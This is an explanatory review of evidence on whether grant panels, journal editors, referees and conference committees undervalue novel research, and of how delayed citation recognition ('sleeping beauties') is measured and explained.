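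### Researchers with a record of novel work

Most funders let evaluators see who is applying, so the novelty of an applicant's past work could affect the score, as could the novelty of the proposal. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, examined all 255 applications from 2008 to 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss programme that funds teams to do breakthrough research. They called a scientist novel if, in the previous three years, the scientist had published a paper citing two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair within five years. The second condition excludes many odd combinations that few other researchers took up.

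Applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded, after adjustment for the applicants' publications, previous funding, discipline and other characteristics. The raw funding gap is smaller. The published percentages imply that novel scientists led about 35 applications and won funding for about 10 of them, or 29%, compared with 47% for everyone else. With so few cases the estimates are imprecise, and the difference in grades only just reached statistical significance. Novel scientists still led 14% of the applications that received the top grade, the same as their share of all applications.

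As with the medical proposals, a little novelty did not lower scores. Teams in which up to a third of members were novel scientists did about as well as teams with none, but those in which more than two thirds were novel scored almost a full point lower.

Novel scientists were also more likely to apply. Ayoubi and colleagues take this as a sign that the panels' bias does not discourage them. But if novel scientists apply more readily, they may submit more weak proposals along with the strong ones, which would lower their average grade even if the panels treated everyone alike. The study measured the novelty of the applicants' earlier papers, not of their proposals, so it cannot show whether the lower grades came from bias or from weaker proposals. Ayoubi and Pezzoni later acknowledged that they had not shown whether the panels were justified. The Swiss funder nevertheless made its requirement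 for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

Evidence from other funders is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reviews a study of the European Research Council in which applicants who had published risky research were less likely to win grants, even if they also had highly cited papers. It also describes a Japanese study in which competitively funded projects produced more novel results than internally funded ones. This held only for high-status researchers; for low-status researchers, competitive funding was associated with less novel results. Evaluators may accept an unfamiliar idea from a well-known researcher that they would reject from an unknown one.

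### Do people dislike new ideas even when they ask for them?

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, proposed a psychological reason for such penalties. They argued that people can want creative ideas and still reject them, because new ideas bring uncertainty. In two laboratory experiments, participants who experienced uncertainty showed a negative bias against creativity compared with practicality. The bias also made them worse at recognising a creative idea. (AI researchers use the term "typicality bias" for a similar preference for familiar text.)

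If this finding is right, giving evaluators more knowledge would not be enough, because the problem would partly be how they feel about uncertainty. But one of the experiments relied on priming, in which a short preliminary task shifts people's attitudes, and many priming results from that period failed to replicate in other laboratories. The finding deserves less weight than the experiments with real proposals. It also fits poorly with one result from those experiments, in which evaluators far from a subject gave higher scores even though they should feel more uncertain.

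### Are very novel proposals worth less?

Evaluators who give novel proposals low scores might be right. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that very novel proposals have lower value on average. Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, a summary of a randomised study of medical grant proposals, also suggests that evaluators may be allowing for a lower rate of success. Research on patents offers some support for this. Ke, Pan and Mao cite a 2001 study by Lee Fleming in which patents with unfamiliar combinations of technologies drew fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more.

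Boudreau and colleagues counter that if evaluators were judging risky proposals accurately, the scores of novel proposals would vary more, and they found no such increase. This isn't very convincing, because two people who know the odds of a lottery will agree on what a ticket is worth, however much the winnings vary. Similar scores could mean that evaluators did not see how much a novel proposal might achieve, or that they saw it and agreed on its average payoff.

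A project's average value is also hard to estimate when most of that value comes from rare successes. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan) describes novel research as more likely to have a major impact, more likely to fail and sometimes slower to be used. Suppose a conventional project is always worth 4 units, while a novel one has a 5% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. The novel project is the better investment because it is worth 5 on average, but an evaluator who scores the most likely outcome will give it zero. A funder who supports 20 such projects has a 36% chance of seeing none succeed, and could then easily conclude that the low scores were right.

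To find out whether evaluators undervalue novel proposals, a funder would need to support a random sample of proposals whatever their scores, follow them for many years and record both failures and successes. It could then compare novel and conventional proposals that had received the same score. Evaluators had undervalued the novel ones if those achieved more on average, but if the results were the same, the lower scores given to novel proposals were fair. The sample would have to be large enough to include the rare successes.

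Such data are scarce because rejection often ends the research. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the lines of research they belonged to. Rejected manuscripts are easier to follow because authors can publish them elsewhere. Some journals favour novel manuscripts, so evaluators do not always penalise novelty.

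## What journals and conferences reject

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals: Annals of Internal Medicine, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and The Lancet. The journals accepted 62 and rejected the other 946. In the end, 808 of the 1,008 appeared in some journal. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, roughly the top 2%. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to referees, a step called desk rejection.

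### Could the journals have missed the top 14 by chance?

The journals could easily have missed all 14 papers without any prejudice against outstanding work, because they accepted so few papers. Suppose they had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 808. The chance of missing the most cited paper would be 746/808, the chance of then missing the second most cited would be 745/807, and so on. Multiplying 14 such fractions gives 0.32, so a random draw would miss all 14 about one time in three.

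According to Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, a review of research on this question, the most cited of the 62 papers the journals accepted ranked 15th in citations. If the journals had chosen 62 papers at random, their most cited paper would have ranked about 13th on average, so they did about as well as chance at picking the most cited papers.

The numbers are too small to rule out some skill. If the journals had been twice as likely to accept a future top paper as an average one, they would still have missed all 14 about 10% of the time, and if they had been three times as likely, about 3% of the time. The record is therefore evidence that the journals were not good at picking out the very best papers, but it doesn't show that they preferred to reject them. Their performance looks slightly worse because none of the papers they accepted reached the top 14, even though a paper in The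 Lancet gets more readers than the same paper would in a minor journal.

The 12 desk rejections are not surprising either. Editors at one or more of the journals desk-rejected 722 manuscripts, about three quarters of the number rejected overall. Chance alone would put 10 or 11 of the 14 top papers in that group.

### Did the journals do better on average?

The same journals did much better with ordinary papers. *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that the 62 accepted papers received more citations on average than the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Papers that the journals rejected after review were also cited more than those that editors had desk-rejected. Clancy reports a weak positive correlation between referees' scores and citations among 89 papers that the journals reviewed and rejected. Among 40 that they reviewed and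 accepted, the correlation was too small to distinguish from noise.

Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones makes journals' judgment look better than it is, because publication in a famous journal itself attracts citations. Comparing rejected papers with one another avoids most of this problem, since none of them appeared in the journal that judged them. Another solution is to compare papers published in the same journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that previously rejected manuscripts received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. The journal's prestige can't explain that gap, because it published both sets of papers.

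*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked papers that the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation had turned down. Of those that other journals published, 57% went to journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited, but only 38% received more citations than the papers the original journal had published that year.

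Referees also show some ability to recognise future top papers in larger samples. Clancy describes a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better referee recommendations were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Even among rejected papers, those with better recommendations received more citations. Economists often circulate drafts before publication, which makes rejected papers easier to trace.

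Editors may also not be trying to predict how often a paper will be cited. In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014), Bloom, then executive editor of the BMJ, says that its research editors look for work that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership. They could correctly reject a paper on a laboratory method that thousands of scientists later cite. Siler and colleagues suggest another explanation, according to a summary of their study by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). Ways of evaluating papers that raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. Editors who can publish only 6% of submissions will rarely regret rejecting an unconventional paper.

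For most rejected papers that are eventually published, the harm is delay. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that other journals published 243 of 331 rejected manuscripts, on average 8.8 months later than the accepted ones. In the three-journal study, no highly cited paper took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere. These papers would probably have taken longer if every journal had missed their importance as the first one did. But about 200 of the study's 1,008 manuscripts never appeared in a journal in recognisable form, and nobody can know how often they would have been cited.

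### Rejected discoveries that won Nobel Prizes

Juan Miguel Campanario, a physicist at the University of Alcalá in Spain, looked for mistakes by starting with work now considered important. For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), he searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures and other accounts by science laureates. He found 24 laureates who had met resistance from journal editors or referees over work that later earned them the prize, and 19 whose discoveries had met scepticism from other scientists.

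Only some of these cases are failures to see importance:

| Discovery | Objection or reason given | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning tunnelling microscope (Binnig and Rohrer) | A referee found the paper "not interesting enough" | Importance |
| Polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA (Mullis) | Editors at Science thought it belonged in a secondary journal | Importance |
| Faster method for nuclear magnetic resonance (Ernst) | Editors twice found it insufficiently original | Originality |
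| Superfluid helium-3 (Lee, Osheroff and Richardson) | A referee said the system could not behave as the authors suggested | Correctness |
| Role of blood vessel lining in relaxing arteries (Furchgott) | A reviewer doubted the procedures and conclusions | Correctness |
| Improved separation of proteins by electric fields (Tiselius) | A biochemistry journal found the paper too "physical" | Fit with the journal |
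| Citric acid cycle (Krebs) | Nature already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks | Space |

Nature offered to keep Krebs's letter until it had room, but he sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. Importance can be hard for an editor to judge, and Richard Ernst later acknowledged that even he and his coauthor had not foreseen how much their idea would change magnetic resonance. By contrast, readers in the right field were enthusiastic about Arne Tiselius's paper as soon as it appeared, although the first journal had rejected it.

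These histories show that editors and referees sometimes reject work of the highest importance, but not how often. Several hundred scientists had won Nobel Prizes by then, and a laureate whose paper passed review easily has no reason to mention it in a lecture. Others may have had rejections they never wrote about. The cases also leave out important work that never recovered from rejection, and the many poor papers that referees rejected with the same words, such as "not interesting enough", which is usually a fair description.

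An earlier collection, *On Influential Books and Journal Articles Initially Rejected* (Campanario, 1995), has the same limitation. Its rejected papers include eight that reported work that later won a Nobel Prize and six that became the most cited papers in the journals that eventually published them.

Campanario and Acedo (2007), in *Rejecting highly cited papers*, wrote to 815 authors of highly cited articles, and 132 replied. Of these, 47 said they had had no problems with referees, editors or other scientists, and the other 85, or 64%, had had some. But scientists with a grievance may have been more eager to reply. Depending on how many of those who didn't reply had had problems, the rate among all 815 could be anywhere from 10% to 94%. The survey also lacks a comparison group. Scientists who write unimportant papers have problems with referees too, so even an exact rate would not show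 that important work gets worse treatment.

### Picking the best papers at a conference

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees. This is a better test because it includes ordinary submissions as well as successful ones. The committees both accepted 22 of the same papers. If they had chosen at random at the same rates, they would have both accepted about 11. This estimate of agreement is rough, since Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a second committee could accept anywhere from 38% to 64% of the papers the first accepted.

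The 2021 repeat used 882 papers and gave a firmer result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The committees also recommended the papers they found most noteworthy for a talk or a special mention. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. About one would be expected by chance, so the committees shared some sense of what was outstanding, but a second committee would still have replaced nearly the whole list. The committees also considered how many people a talk would interest, which may be more subjective than quality.

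Noise can produce this result even when no one dislikes unusual papers. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are outstanding, a committee that recognises half of them and mistakes 5% of the ordinary papers for outstanding ones will pick about five outstanding papers and about 50 ordinary ones. Being more selective doesn't solve the problem, because outstanding papers are rare and many ordinary ones can be overrated by chance. The 2021 organisers similarly concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the conference's decisions more arbitrary.

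The 2014 referees were asked whether each paper might have a major impact. The two committees' average answers had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall quality scores. Referees seem to agree less about importance than about overall quality, though some of the difference may arise because the impact question had only two possible answers, while the quality scale had ten.

Referees' confidence in their own reviews predicted an accepted paper's citations better than either score did. Their confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with later citations, compared with 0.16 for the question about impact. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes referees more confident and also brings a paper more citations. Another possibility is that confidence reflects how many researchers work on a topic. The highest confidence rating required a referee to be very familiar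 with the relevant literature, and a topic that many referees know well also has many researchers who might cite a paper about it. If so, papers on familiar topics get more citations, and a paper on an unfamiliar topic could be important for years before it is cited much.

### Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found that the journals it studied favoured novelty rather than penalising it. The study analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals Cell and Cell Reports, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals from the Institute of Physics.

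They measured novelty from the journals in each paper's reference list. For every pair of journals, they compared how often papers cite the two together with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. They expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the random average, so a low score means an unusual combination. They used a paper's 10th percentile score to measure the novelty of its most unusual combinations, and its median score to measure how conventional its typical combinations are. A paper can be high on both if most of its references are standard for its field but a few form unusual combinations.

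The researchers then compared papers within the same journal, adjusting for factors such as the number of authors and references. The most novel fifth of papers were 5.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6). Overall, 32% of papers in the data were accepted. Conventionality had a larger advantage, 19.9 points, although Cell favoured less conventional papers. Novelty was most successful when authors connected it to a familiar body of work.

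When the number of different journals a paper cited, relative to the length of its reference list, rose by one standard deviation, its chance of acceptance fell by 4.6 percentage points. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest this may be related to the poorer evaluations that interdisciplinary grant proposals receive. A journal could therefore favor unusual combinations and still be more likely to reject work that draws on many fields.

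Other results count against common explanations for bias. Referees did not disagree more about novel papers, so editors who wanted a consensus had no special reason to reject them. Novel papers also received slightly more citations in their first year. The five-year data covered fewer papers and were inconclusive.

The main weakness is that the sample lacks about half of the papers that Cell rejected, mostly because the researchers could not find a published version. Suppose a journal accepts 10 of 100 novel manuscripts and 10 of 100 conventional ones. If researchers can trace 60 of the rejected conventional manuscripts but only 40 of the rejected novel ones, they will calculate acceptance rates of 14% for conventional manuscripts and 20% for novel ones, and see a preference for novelty where none exists. Teplitskiy and colleagues could not calculate novelty for the papers they failed to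 trace, so they could not test for this bias directly.

The researchers compared the submitted and published versions of 2,778 papers sent to Cell. The novelty scores of the two versions had a correlation of 0.75, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. This makes it less likely that changes during review explain the results, but the check seems to include only papers that were eventually published. In the strongest results at Cell, the researchers say novelty at least doubled the acceptance rate. Missing data would have to be very uneven to explain that, with rejected novel papers traced less than half as often as rejected conventional ones.

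The study is strong evidence against a general rule that journals reject unusual work. It is weaker evidence that journals recognise importance, since a trivial paper may also have an unusual reference list. Authors may also send their most unusual work to a journal like Cell only when the results are impressive.

Novel papers may still take longer to get accepted. Information Matters (2022) describes an analysis of about 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to process more novel papers. The extra time could come from reluctant referees or from useful revisions.

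### Why finished papers may do better than proposals

The medical school's grant experiment suggested, though not conclusively, that evaluators penalize highly novel proposals. Misha Teplitskiy warns in University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) that novel ideas may still face a disadvantage in these early stages, when nobody knows whether they will work. A model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, which Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss, explains how unbiased evaluators could reject a novel idea as a proposal but welcome it as a paper.

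Suppose referees think a surprising hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and a conventional one a 90% chance. Before the research is done, a funder can expect the surprising project to fail. Now suppose each team finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if its hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the referees should raise the probability of the surprising hypothesis to 69%, a change of 59 percentage points, and that of the conventional one to 99%, a change of only 9. Referees who value papers by how much they learn from them should prefer the surprising one.

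On this account, researchers submitting a finished paper can persuade a sceptic with their result, which applicants don't yet have. The model assumes that referees understand the result and know what it would change. Having a result helps less when referees already believe the claim but can't see its use.

### Editors judge importance, referees mostly judge soundness

Bloom points out that journals combine two jobs, although people often blame peer review for every rejection. Specialists assess whether the authors did the work properly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Editors, often advised by the same specialists, choose the papers that are most interesting or important for their readers. When editors at selective journals undervalue a paper in making this choice, they often do so before any referee sees it.

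The University of Vermont describes a 2026 analysis of more than 110,000 manuscripts submitted to the journals Science and Science Advances between 2015 and 2020. Editors rejected about 80% of submissions to Science and over 70% of those to Science Advances without review. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a 2026 article, describes desk rejection as typically one editor's quick decision, often based on little more than the title and abstract. When several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly, and the disagreements came from subjective criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

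Editors with so little time may judge a manuscript by something other than its content. Science and Science Advances accepted 11.6% of manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those from the least prestigious. The researchers couldn't judge the quality of the manuscripts, so they don't know how much of the gap comes from better work and how much from the institution's prestige.

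Referees may not be looking for importance at all. Clancy describes a study of the reviews of 167 articles that the American Sociological Review published in the 1970s. None of the reviews explicitly discussed how often other researchers might cite the paper. Only about 20% of positive comments and 6% of negative ones concerned the choice of topic. Most comments gave a general impression, discussed the soundness of the argument or made a specific criticism. The reviewers' scores had no statistically significant relationship with later citations.

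Teplitskiy and colleagues examined the decisions of editors and referees separately. Editors were 5.6 percentage points more likely to send the most novel fifth of papers to referees than the least novel fifth, and 14.5 points more likely at Cell. Referees showed no strong preference, except at the physics journals, where they were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel papers. Among papers with equally favourable reviews, editors were 7.0 points more likely to accept the most novel fifth, and 18.1 points more likely at Cell.

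The editors at Cell clearly valued unusual work, while the editors at the three medical journals did little better than chance at finding the papers that would become most cited. These results are compatible because an editor can see from the abstract that a combination of ideas is unusual, but has to predict what other people will do with it.

### Bold claims and demanding reviews

Nature Communications, a large journal covering the natural sciences, publishes its referees' reports alongside many of its papers. Two 2026 studies used these reports to look at what authors and referees wrote.

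Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, analysed 15,328 papers. They used a language model to find sentences in each introduction that promoted the paper's contribution, and measured novelty from the reference lists. Among highly novel papers, those with stronger promotional language received more positive reviews. Among moderately novel papers, referees disagreed more about novelty when the promotional language was stronger. For papers with very high or very low novelty, promotional language had almost no relationship to this disagreement.

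Referees may often need authors to tell them why an unusual paper matters. If so, good work may lose credit because its authors are modest or don't know the referees' field. But authors may also write more boldly when their results are better, so adding enthusiastic sentences to an introduction might achieve little. Yang and Zhang also used the published introductions, which authors could have changed in response to the reviews. But when they compared 50 papers with earlier drafts, the content related to novelty had barely changed in more than 80% of cases.

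Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used language models to break the peer review correspondence on 8,000 papers into individual comments and replies. They scored how strong each criticism was, how good the comment was and how much work the revision required. Papers with higher scores on these measures received more citations. The difference in citations was largest when strong criticism concerned a paper's concepts or its novelty and contribution. Referees' comments about novelty were among the least constructive, and authors disputed them more often than any other kind.

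The sample contains only accepted papers, and this alone can create a link between harsh reviews and importance. Suppose an editor rates importance from 1 to 5, referees rate their approval from 1 to 5, and the journal accepts papers whose ratings add up to at least 7. An accepted paper with an approval rating of 2 must have an importance rating of 5, while one with an approval rating of 5 needs only a 2 for importance. Among accepted papers, harsh reviews will then go with greater importance even if the two are unrelated among all submissions. Referees may still attack the most important papers hardest, or tough reviews may make papers better, but the link is not enough to show either.

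Telling these explanations apart would require examining harshly reviewed papers that the editor rejected, but Nature Communications does not publish reviewer reports on rejected papers. Jiang and colleagues also counted citations for only three years after publication, which is too short to identify a paper whose importance takes a decade to emerge.

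## How late recognition is measured, and what causes it

Most papers' yearly citations peak within a few years of publication and then decline. A few papers receive almost no citations for ten, thirty or even a hundred years before researchers start to cite them heavily. These papers look like strong evidence that people undervalue important work, since anyone could have read them during those years.

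All of these papers were published, so the neglect came from readers rather than from editors and referees. (Most of the highly cited papers that leading medical journals rejected were published elsewhere within months.) But universities and funders often use early citation counts to judge researchers, and a committee that did so would have given too little credit to the people who wrote the neglected papers.

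### From "delayed recognition" to "sleeping beauties"

Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index, an early database of which papers cite which. He introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay and later proposed a numerical test for it. A paper qualified if it had at most 10 citations ten years after publication and ten times as many after twenty years.

*Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) traced the citations to Garfield's essay and found that it was also slow to gain attention. The essay appeared in Current Contents, a magazine Garfield owned and edited, and other researchers cited it only 10 times in its first 25 years. The yearly count then rose to a peak of 19 in 2018. However, the essay fails Garfield's own test, because the test includes self-citations and he had cited it 16 times by 1990.

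The subject drew much more attention after *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) gave papers recognized late a more memorable name. About three quarters of the later citations to Garfield's essay come from publications that also cite van Raan, although van Raan did not cite Garfield.

Van Raan described a sleeping beauty by three quantities:

- the depth of its sleep, meaning the average number of citations per year in the quiet period (at most one for a "deep sleep", between one and two for a "less deep" one)
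- the length of that period
- the intensity of its awakening, meaning the number of citations per year over the following four years.

Of roughly a million papers from 1988, van Raan found 48 that were hardly cited for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. Such papers were about 6 times rarer when the period of neglect was twice as long, and almost 100 times rarer when the later citation rate was twice as high.

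### The beauty coefficient

Ke and colleagues objected that such cutoffs are arbitrary, and proposed a score that any paper can receive. Let c_t be the number of citations a paper gets t years after publication, and suppose the yearly count peaks at c_m in year t_m. Draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the peak. Its height in year t is

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t / t_m

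The beauty coefficient B adds up how far the paper falls below this line each year, divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

B = sum from t = 0 to t_m of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Two papers could both peak at 10 citations in year 4, one with no earlier citations and the other with two in each of the previous three years.

| Years since publication | Straight line | Silent paper: citations | Added to B | Quiet paper: citations | Added to B |
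|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total (B)** | | | **15** | | **4.5** |

Six early citations are enough to cut the score from 15 to 4.5. A paper whose citations grow steadily, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, scores 0 because they lie on its line. A paper that peaks in the year it appears also scores 0. Papers whose citations rise faster than the line score below zero.

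The awakening year is the year when the paper's count is furthest below the line. (Ke and colleagues measure the distance at right angles to the line, which gives the same year.) In both examples it is year 3, the last year before the jump.

If a paper has no citations before it peaks at P citations in year T, the formula simplifies to B = P(T − 1)/2. A paper that gets no citations for 15 years and two in the sixteenth scores 15, the same as the silent paper in the table. So B measures how late and sudden the attention was, and a moderate score does not mean the paper ever became important.

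B also depends on how much researchers in a field cite. Doubling the silent paper's yearly citation counts raises its score from 15 to 30, because the formula divides by 1 in years without citations. Fields with many citations can therefore produce higher scores for the same degree of neglect. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, say that doubling all of a paper's yearly counts leaves B unchanged, which is true of the quiet paper but not of the silent one.

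### Late recognition is a matter of degree

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences, using a database called Web of Science. Scores ran from −12 to 11,600. The great majority were low, and nowhere in the range was there a gap that would separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. These are some of the 15 highest:

| Paper | Published | Awakening year | B |
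|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Turkevich, Stevenson and Hillier, on colloidal gold | 1951 | 1997 | 4,273 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson, on statistical inference about proportions | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

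Ke and colleagues tested whether chance could produce such records, using two models and about 385,000 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. In the first, they swapped citations between papers at random, keeping each paper's citation total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B in the shuffled data was 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722. The second model gave each new paper random references, weighted towards papers that already had many citations. It also produced a much narrower range of scores than the real data.

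At least in physics, then, late surges can't be explained by random citation or by papers gaining citations because they are already well known. Something else made researchers turn to these papers when they did, but the models can't show whether it was the correction of an old mistake or the arrival of a new use.

### Is delayed recognition a myth?

Garfield turned sceptical of delayed recognition in the same year that van Raan popularised the subject. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, followed 450,000 papers from 1980 for twenty years. They looked for papers with few citations in the first five years but at least 50, or ten times the journal's typical number, in the next fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant work is well cited within three to five years.

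Late recognition is also rare in medical research. van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, found about 4.3 million papers that received at most one citation a year for five years. Only 5,247 of them, roughly one in 800, averaged five or more citations a year over the next five years.

These low rates are compatible with Ke and colleagues' description of the phenomenon as "not exceptional". It varies continuously, as human height does, and people over two metres tall are still rare. Van Raan had already described the distribution as continuous in 2004.

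The number of sleeping beauties a study finds depends heavily on how it defines them. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) examines physics papers that had at most one citation a year for five years. It finds 3,994 sleeping beauties if an awakening requires an average of 5 citations a year over the next two years, 87 if it requires 10, two if it requires 20, and none if it requires 50. Miura and colleagues report 36,847, but they define sleeping beauties as the top 1% by B among the 5% most cited papers, so their definition fixes the number in advance.

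The length of the study matters too. The 15 papers with the highest B all have awakening years at least 46 years after publication. Glänzel and Garfield's method would have missed all of them because they were still unrecognized after twenty years.

A rate per 10,000 papers makes the problem look smaller than it is, because most papers never become important. If one paper in a hundred became highly cited, Glänzel and Garfield's sample would contain 4,500 such papers, and their 60 late ones would be 1.3% of them. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) compares late papers with early ones more directly. It measures each paper's yearly citations against the average for its field, which removes some of the differences between fields. Among 5.4 million papers from 1980 to 1990, it found 315 with a late surge in citations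 and 2,130 with an early one, or about one late paper for every seven early ones. This ratio overstates the share of late papers, because it includes early papers only if their citations later collapsed, which leaves out the classics that researchers keep citing.

Severe delays followed by heavy use are therefore rare, even among successful papers. But "myth" is too strong, because a twenty-year study cannot detect the longest delays. Glänzel and Garfield also identify significant research by its citations, so their conclusion does not account for important work that nobody ever cited.

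### Importance that early readers could have seen

A late peak in citations shows when researchers began to use a paper, but early readers undervalued it only if they could have recognised its importance with the knowledge and tools of their time.

Among the 15 papers with the highest B, Wilson's 1927 paper is probably the best candidate for one whose importance people missed. It shows how to calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for a proportion. Suppose a treatment works for all ten patients who try it. The usual method, based on the normal distribution, gives a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd after only ten patients. Wilson's method gives an interval from 72% to 100%. Readers in 1927 could have tried this example and seen the advantage. But the formula is harder to work out by hand, and some people may have used it without citing the paper.

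The sociologist Bernard Barber examined why scientists would overlook something they could have seen in a 1961 article in Science. In its subtitle, he complained that scholars had scrutinised religious and ideological resistance to discoveries but not resistance by scientists themselves. The biologist Joshua Lederberg quotes this subtitle in a letter to Campanario, *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004). According to Mir and Ausloos, Barber's examples involve ideas that went against accepted theory, specialists who resisted outsiders, and discoverers with low professional standing.

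Low standing cannot explain the neglect of a paper by Einstein, or of one by Pearson, an influential statistician. Active resistance does not explain long periods without citations well either, because scientists who attack a paper usually cite it. Indifference is a better explanation, although refusing to discuss an idea is also a form of resistance.

### Discoveries that arrive too early

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent asked whether calling a discovery "ahead of its time" means anything more than that people ignored it. To avoid a circular definition, he called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

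Stent's main example was the discovery by Oswald Avery and colleagues, announced in 1944, that DNA carries hereditary information. Many biologists thought DNA was too simple to do this, since it has only four kinds of building block, while proteins vary enormously. Stent argued that they had no way to connect Avery's result to what they knew. He also thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims, according to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*. If he was right, evaluators can be justified in giving low marks to a correct and very important discovery.

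The example is disputed. Pirie (1972), in *Avery in Retrospect*, points to evidence that many biologists quickly recognised the significance of the result. Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, asks why the result did not immediately lead to a new way of thinking, and Mir and Ausloos report that he attributed the delay to purely technical reasons. Scientists may well have seen why the claim mattered but doubted that it was true, in which case the dispute was about its correctness.

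Stent's criterion also doesn't specify who must be able to follow the logical steps. A connection that is simple for a chemist may be impossible for a geneticist, so a discovery can be premature for one referee and timely for another. People also decide that a discovery was premature only in retrospect, as Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986) observe in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, and hindsight makes the missing steps look shorter than they were.

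### Importance that came later

The 1958 paper on making graphite oxide is a much clearer case of work whose importance did not yet exist when it was published. Its awakening year is 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphite oxide is a common starting material for making graphene. A reader in 1958 could have understood the method perfectly and had no reason to expect that thousands of others would need it.

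Van Raan describes a similar case, a 1994 theoretical study of flat honeycomb sheets of silicon. It received almost no citations for nearly 15 years, until graphene researchers became interested in related materials. More than half of the sleeping beauties he identified in physics, chemistry, and engineering and computer science were application-oriented. Such papers may have been overlooked because the technology that could use them did not exist yet, although some may have been useful from the start.

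The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen was never obscure, and Niels Bohr published a reply the same year. But it described a thought experiment about distant particles whose properties stay linked, and for decades nobody could test or use this effect. By the 1990s, physicists were working on ways to use it in cryptography and computing. Physicists in 1935 may have correctly judged the paper to be a deep puzzle that gave them little to do next.

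The timing of the awakenings also points to outside causes. Thirteen of the top 15 papers have awakening years between 1994 and 2007, though they were published between 1901 and 1958. If each awakening had depended on a reader noticing that earlier readers had undervalued the paper, the dates should be more scattered. Part of the clustering is built in, because B is higher for papers that waited longer and the data end in 2011. New materials, cheap computing and new fields that needed old methods are more likely explanations than the growth of science. Growth means more papers and more citations each year, but Miura and colleagues found that older papers had not gained citations on average as a result.

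### Readers in another field

Ke and colleagues found that the top 1,000 papers by B received unusually many citations from outside their own discipline. For about 80% of them, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields.

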